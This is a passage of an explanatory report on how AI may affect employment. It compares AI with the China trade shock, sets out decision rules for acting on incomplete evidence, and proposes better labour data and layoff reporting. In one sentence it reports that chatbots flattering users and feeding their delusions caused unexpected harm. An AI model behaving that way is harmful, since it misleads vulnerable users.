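These differences matter because better-paid workers coped well with the China shock. Over 16 years, the lowest-paid manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. The better-paid workers tended to leave exposed firms early, whereas low-paid workers more often stayed until the mass layoffs. Places with many educated people also did better. Raleigh in North Carolina and San Jose in California were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports, but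 Ozimek says both "did just fine".

EIG's figures describe exposed workers in general, but so far any harm seems to fall on the youngest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports signs of this. EIG notes that the China shock was hardest on people who had not been in their jobs long or had a weak attachment to work. New graduates have little experience, few contacts and perhaps no savings, and in this respect they may resemble the factory workers who suffered most.

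David Autor, who helped measure the China shock, also rejects comparing it to AI, but for less comforting reasons. He expects AI to displace people by taking over functions within many kinds of jobs, not by eliminating any one profession. American firms had good reason to resist Chinese competition, which they experienced as "a pure negative competitive shock". Many will welcome AI because it makes them more productive, so they may speed up the displacement.

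### If many occupations shrink at once

Spreading job losses across the country protects the worst-hit places but does not limit the total. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that a third of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports lost their jobs, and that losses in each place were proportional to its exposure. It shows results for two rates of job loss among workers exposed to AI.

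| | China shock | AI, small loss | AI, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers exposed | 5% | 27% | 27% |
| Share of those who lose their jobs | 33% | 6% | 36% |
| Jobs lost nationally | 1.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Jobs lost in the ten hardest-hit zones | About 10% | About 2% | About 12% |

If national job losses from AI matched those from the China shock, even the places most exposed to AI would lose only about 2% of their jobs, which supports EIG's argument. But if AI displaced just over a third of exposed workers, the average place would do about as badly as the worst-hit places did in the China shock.

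EIG's case also depends on displaced people finding work elsewhere. This was easier during the China shock because 82% of American workers were in industries that faced no increase in Chinese imports. An engineer from a failing electronics plant could move to one of those industries. If AI reduced hiring in accounting, programming and marketing at the same time, people leaving one occupation would find fewer openings in the others too. EIG's evidence that educated workers recover well comes from the China shock, the 2007–2009 recession and the decline of coal mining, and none of these fell mainly on educated workers.

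Ozimek answers that well-paid people can move down to slightly worse jobs, while people already in the lowest-paid jobs cannot. However, displaced graduates would then compete for jobs that less-educated people now hold. Some less-educated people could end up unemployed even though AI cannot do their work.

EIG expects economic policy to be more useful against a broad shock than a local one. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates for the whole country but not for one furniture town. Lower rates would help if employers responded to higher spending by hiring, but would help less if they responded by using more AI, an option employers did not have in the boom of the 1960s. If employers did turn to AI, Ozimek suggests subsidising wages, which rapid growth would make easier to afford. He expects voters to insist on sharing the gains. Local losses had little influence on how Congress voted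 on trade with China, but politicians might find it harder to ignore losses in every district at once.

EIG also thinks that a shock this large would take time because companies would have to build enormous numbers of data centres. Prices of information-processing equipment are already rising at the fastest pace since 1959. This limit would weaken if the computing needed to replace a worker became much cheaper. EIG concedes that if AI did upend the labour market overnight, comparing it with the China shock or any other precedent would be pointless.

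### A change in plain view

AI is easier to observe than trade or social media was. Nobody tested in advance how Chinese imports would affect each town, and Meta kept much of its research on teenagers to itself. By contrast, AI developers test their models before releasing them and publish many of the results. Some of their leaders also predict severe disruption, and the press covers both the results and the predictions heavily. The Stimson Center wrote in 2025 that a change like AI had rarely been "in plain view yet elicited so little forethought".

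These tests show what AI can do, which is a poor guide to what will happen when people use it. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. They add that many people expected AI-driven election manipulation, which had not materialised by 2025, while the harm from chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions surprised most observers.

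Publicity can also make attribution harder. Social media companies played down their products' effects, but a company cutting staff may have reason to exaggerate AI's role, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales. In April 2026 Snap announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, 16% of its staff. Rogelberg cites this as an example of technology companies using AI to justify layoffs, although many economists see little evidence of mass displacement so far. Checking such a claim would require evidence from inside the company about whether AI took over those employees' tasks.

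More information has not produced agreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked. It notes that colleagues with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI's timing and risks. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In one large survey of experts, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people disagree even about things they can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading.

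AI's visibility has made its new abilities easier to notice, but showing what they cause and agreeing on how much they matter are not much easier.

Commercial interests make agreement harder. A developer that says AI could replace half of junior office workers is also telling customers and investors how capable its product is. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to nearly $20 billion in March 2026, according to Thompson. Anthropic's warnings may still be sincere, since they also attract regulation and public hostility.

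People who offer reassurance have interests too. Apollo and Citadel Securities make their money in financial markets, where expectations about AI affect prices. EIG campaigns for more skilled immigration to struggling regions, and its finding that educated people make places resilient supports that policy. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the essay, suggests that it remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

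Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A stake in the outcome is a reason to give more weight to claims that others can check, although it does not show that a claim is false. Other economists can recalculate how exposed each occupation is to AI, but nobody outside Snap can easily check whether AI made 1,000 of its employees unnecessary.

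## How to act before the evidence is complete

Governments, employers and schools have to make some decisions about AI before forecasters agree and companies open their records. Waiting can also do harm. The surge in Chinese imports was over by the time economists had measured the damage it did.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge explained why it is hard to choose when to act. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

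*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today these harms are well known, but too much else depends on cars for anyone to change them quickly. Businesses also acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Facebook could have redesigned its website easily when only colleges used it, but by 2026 it took a lawsuit by 29 states to get a default time limit for teenagers.

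Societies can sometimes overcome this dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also reviews about forty years of environmental and safety problems, and finds that governments handled many of them well. Regulators began to clean up car exhausts only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they understood the pollutants and eventually caught up. Engineers could not calculate every risk of nuclear power and aviation, but a small number of expert operators could build in several layers of protection.

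Governments did worse when the harm came through a mechanism scientists had only just discovered, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They also struggled when the harm depended on how people used a technology, as with smartphones, or when one name covered many different technologies. The article gives AI as an example of a name that covers many technologies, and the harm from AI also depends on how people use it.

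Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also advised keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling think his readers have neglected this advice (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A school authority that tries an AI tutor in three schools for a year can change its mind more easily than one that signs a ten-year contract for all its schools.

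Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions for new technologies, but Croy points out that for most technologies people know something about the effects, though not everything. The effects of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars were in 1908. People who must decide early therefore need a way to use rough probabilities.

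### How likely must the harm be?

Weather forecasters have long used a simple model of this choice. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to 1922. In it, a person can either pay a cost *C* for protection or risk a larger loss *L*. The table is based on one from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre.

| | Harm comes | No harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | *C* | *C* |
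| **Do not act** | *L* | 0 |

If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting always costs *C*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

*p > C/L*

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 10, the threshold is 10%, so an alarm can justify action even if it is probably false. In the earlier example of 1,000 technologies, only 17% of alarms were right, but acting on 100 of them would cost 100 and avert losses of 170.

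The rule assumes that the action prevents the whole loss, that the decision cannot wait, and that people know both costs and care only about the average result. Early action seldom prevents all the loss. If it prevents only a share *a* of it, the threshold rises to *C/(aL)*.

| Share of the loss that action averts | Probability needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
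| 10% | Never worthwhile |

If the action averts half of each loss, responding to the same 100 alarms still costs 100 but prevents only 85 in losses. Someone proposing a retraining programme for workers exposed to AI therefore needs evidence both that jobs are at risk and that retraining works.

A measure can also avert less of the loss because people ignore it. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model a warning that only some people obey. The warning does less good, but those who ignore it save the cost of protection, so the threshold stays at 10%. If false alarms make people more likely to ignore later warnings, however, each one costs more than *C*.

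### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting for better evidence can save the cost of acting on a false alarm. Suppose the probability of harm is 20% and a tenth of the loss would occur during a year's delay, after which people would act only if the new evidence pointed to harm. The table shows the average cost of each choice, with the last two rows allowing for a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Choice | Average cost |
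|---|---|
| Never act | 2.0 |
| Act now | 1.0 |
| Wait for evidence that settles the question | 0.4 |
| Wait for a test that detects 80% of real harms | 0.76 |
| Wait for a test that detects 36% of real harms | 1.46 |

Waiting is the best choice if the evidence will be good, but worse than acting now if it will be poor. The last row matches the test of American productivity figures, which had about a 36% chance of detecting a one-point effect from AI. If a test this weak found nothing, the probability of harm would fall only from 20% to about 14%. That would still be high enough to justify acting, so waiting for the result would have been pointless.

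Waiting a year may also make the same action more expensive, as Collingridge's dilemma describes. In this example, waiting for conclusive evidence is still the better choice unless the delay makes acting more than four times as expensive.

The rule is least useful for catastrophes. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of acting, a probability of 0.01% is enough to justify acting, but nobody can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate it. The rule can still show how unlikely a catastrophe would have to be to justify doing nothing.

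### Minimum viable evidence

The model treats the arrival of new evidence as a matter of time. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that evidence about technology arrives late partly because companies benefit from the delay. The University of Cambridge summarises the cycle they describe:

1. Companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack money and data.
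2. Those scientists cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time.
3. Without such evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. Companies that face no regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

At present, designers and scientists often need evidence that a product causes harm before they can test ways of making it safer. Orben and Matias want research on harms and research on remedies to proceed at the same time. Under their proposal, called "minimum viable evidence", a panel of experts, members of the public or people from the affected communities would decide how much evidence of harm was enough to begin testing remedies. The panel would require less evidence if the company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

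Testing a remedy is much less burdensome than imposing it on everyone, so the decision rule requires less evidence for a test. For example, in 2020 a panel could have treated Meta's secrecy about its research on teenagers as a reason to begin trials of hidden "like" counts or a night-time block. Instead, those measures became part of a legal settlement in 2026.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Researchers cannot change an app's design for a trial unless the company cooperates or a law compels it to, and lowering the standard of evidence does not provide that cooperation or legal power. Secrecy is also weak evidence of harm, because a company may withhold data to protect users' privacy, which was partly why Facebook did so after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The lower standard is easier to defend as an incentive for companies to be open than as an inference about what they are hiding.

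Orben and Matias would also let the public report harms to a registry, much as drivers report car crashes. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related plan for a public list of possible harms that scientists have not yet confirmed. Problems would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. If 500 people report that a chatbot harmed them, researchers still won't know how common the harm is or how many of those people would have suffered it without the chatbot. The list would therefore be more useful for choosing what to study than for deciding what to ban.

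In 1941 such a list would surely have included radio crime dramas. Before public attention moved on, researchers might then have tested whether the dramas harmed children.

A more demanding idea is to make companies prove their products are safe. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* reports that a former US Surgeon General called for social media companies to do this. But companies would have the same problems measuring harm as their critics do. Small trials can miss effects on a whole school or country, so a trial that found no harm would not prove that a platform was safe for society.

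### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They think that waiting for strong evidence will favour action on the harms that are easiest to measure. For example, developers can easily check whether a language model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but models trained not to make such remarks still show subtler biases in the words they associate with that group.

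A good record can also be misleading when failures are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would have happened 39% of the time.

Their proposal depends on separating two kinds of regulation:

- **Substantive regulation** limits what developers may do with AI, for instance by banning a use.
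- **Process regulation** governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals for process rules. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

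Fear of lawsuits may have kept figures on harm out of an Instagram presentation, and lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products. Process rules could also weaken this fear. If every developer must keep records of these dangers and outsiders can examine them, a company gains less by avoiding the subject.

Developers may object that the paperwork is burdensome and will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it, and that stricter laws would follow only if the information persuaded people to pass them. The first reply applies less well to small firms. The second is stronger, but people can misread information, as they did when they took growth in computer output as a sign that American factories were healthy.

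The 15 goals mostly concern AI models and the companies that build them, so meeting them would provide little information about what happens to people's jobs. Equivalent goals for trade with China would have led to excellent records of Chinese factories without covering the towns whose industries competed with them.

### When early action is the mistake

Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. If the US government had believed *The Triple Revolution* in 1964, it might have reorganised the welfare system around mass unemployment just before a boom. UDLAP's summary of Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's chapter on social media warns that policies based on incomplete data can mislead, and that strict ones can deprive people of a technology's benefits. Mansfield and colleagues would begin by correcting the recurring faults in research on digital harms, so that studies of children and AI do not repeat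 them.

Historians have also documented the opposite mistake. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Some people who ask for more evidence about AI also have money at stake, but that does not make their doubts wrong.

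The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The best-known call for evidence-based AI policy, which Casper and colleagues criticise, sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" measures, and Casper and colleagues mostly want measures that impose little burden. Both positions fit the decision rule, which requires more evidence for actions that are more burdensome or less effective.

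Guaranteeing that a decision can be reversed is harder than either side suggests. Laws become entrenched too, because officials, lawyers and software companies build their work around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends early controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn, but concedes that this would move some power from elected politicians to experts. Putting an expiry date in a law would help, because the legislature would have to vote to renew it once results were available.

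A government can also design a measure so that it produces evidence. Australia restricted teenagers' social media accounts everywhere on the same day, which left researchers with no comparison group. If it had started in two states and added the others a year later, researchers could have compared states, as economists compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. If the restriction works, the delay would have left children in some states unprotected for a year, but Australia would have had a better chance of finding out whether it works.

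### What to record in advance

Researchers can estimate a change only if someone recorded what came before it. Early surveys about social media often asked teenagers about "screen time" as a whole, and nobody can go back to 2011 to ask which platforms they were using. A baseline for AI would record things that may soon change, such as how much training new graduates receive and which tasks their employers give them. It is already late to start recording these in occupations where hiring of young people has fallen.

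Researchers can also publish their methods and thresholds before they see the results. That would have prevented them from choosing 2023 as the start of a productivity revival after seeing growth pick up that year. Governments could go further and commit to a response if a threshold is crossed, as they do with unemployment benefits. For example, a law might extend support for young jobseekers if young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 10% relative to other occupations for a year. The support would then start without politicians having to agree that AI was the cause.

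But a threshold can miss harm if it is set on the wrong measure. In the 1990s a sensible economist might have judged whether trade was doing harm by the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' wages, which would have missed the collapse of furniture towns. Setting thresholds for several measures, including local ones, is safer.

Independent researchers also need access to company data, which European law now gives them for large social media platforms. With such access in 2019, academics could have checked Meta's claims about teenagers against its own surveys.

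### Better data on jobs and places

In ARI's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), dated 9 September, a group of economists asked the US Secretary of Labor for better data on AI and work. They included Autor, who helped measure the China shock, and Bernanke, who was not forecasting a recession in January 2008, although one had already begun. Others came from the free-market American Enterprise Institute. The signatories said they disagreed about what AI would do and how governments should respond.

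They suggested two main changes to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey:

- **A larger sample and more replies.** The survey last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households, and a smaller share of them now answer it.
- **Extra questions about AI.** These would cover entry-level work and training.

A larger survey would make it easier to see losses in small groups, which national averages hid during the China shock. The improvement would be gradual, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. Anthropic's test on the same survey could miss about 400,000 lost jobs, and doubling the sample would reduce that to roughly 280,000. The economists added that better data would allow more advanced scenario planning, in which officials decide beforehand what they might do if, for example, robots displaced many factory workers within a few years.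 Such planning would have helped in 2000, when economists knew that laid-off workers seldom moved but few had considered what a sudden rise in imports would do to them.

Linking existing records may be cheaper than collecting new ones. Beech points out that the Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use and keeps records that follow workers from one employer to another, but has not linked the two. Linked records would let economists compare workers at firms that adopted AI with similar workers at firms that did not. If economists had had comparable records on automation and imports, they could have begun years earlier to separate the factory job losses caused by each. A growing number of states also record job titles, which the national records lack.

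### Prices and demand

Even excellent employment data would not show why one occupation exposed to AI shrinks while another grows. If AI lets an accounting firm do each job with 20% less labour, and labour is its only cost, the effect on employment depends largely on what happens to prices and how customers respond.

| What happens | Price | Work sold | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the saving as profit | No change | No change | −20% |
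| It cuts prices, and customers buy slightly more | −20% | +10% | −12% |
| It cuts prices, and customers buy much more | −20% | +50% | +20% |

The accountants' exposure to AI is the same in every row, so economists would need data on prices and sales to tell which row applies. The American Economic Association's summary of an expert meeting adds that they would need to measure competition, because firms with few rivals can keep more of the savings. Many of the markets where AI could raise productivity may not be very competitive.

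Such data would have improved the forecasts that treated exposure as a count of lost jobs, for instance by showing whether cheaper advice was bringing financial advisers new customers. Anyone using price data would have to adjust for changes in quality to avoid repeating the errors that statisticians made with electric light.

### Bills and layoff reports

In August 2026, Beech described two bipartisan bills before Congress on these data gaps, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Both would require the federal government to collect new data on AI's effects on work. The Department of Labor had also announced plans for an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would work with the main statistical agencies to publish regular analyses of AI adoption, lost jobs and wages.

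American law already requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs and plant closures, but the notices go to state and local governments, which do not pass them on to the federal government. A national register of these notices, sorted by industry and county, could have shown people in one furniture town how many others were in the same position, long before economists published their estimates.

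These notices would miss much of AI's effect on jobs. They leave out remote workers, independent contractors and the staff of smaller employers. They also record only dismissals, while the clearest sign of harm so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people. No federal source reliably shows when a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

A law could also require firms to state which layoffs were due to AI, but the answers would depend on how each firm wanted to explain its layoffs. One company might blame AI to impress investors, and another might avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. Official labels also understated the harm from trade, since claims under the programme for workers displaced by imports reflected only a small part of it. It would be more useful to make firms report how many people they employ in each occupation, how many they hire and what they use AI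 for. Economists could then estimate for themselves what share of the job losses was due to AI.
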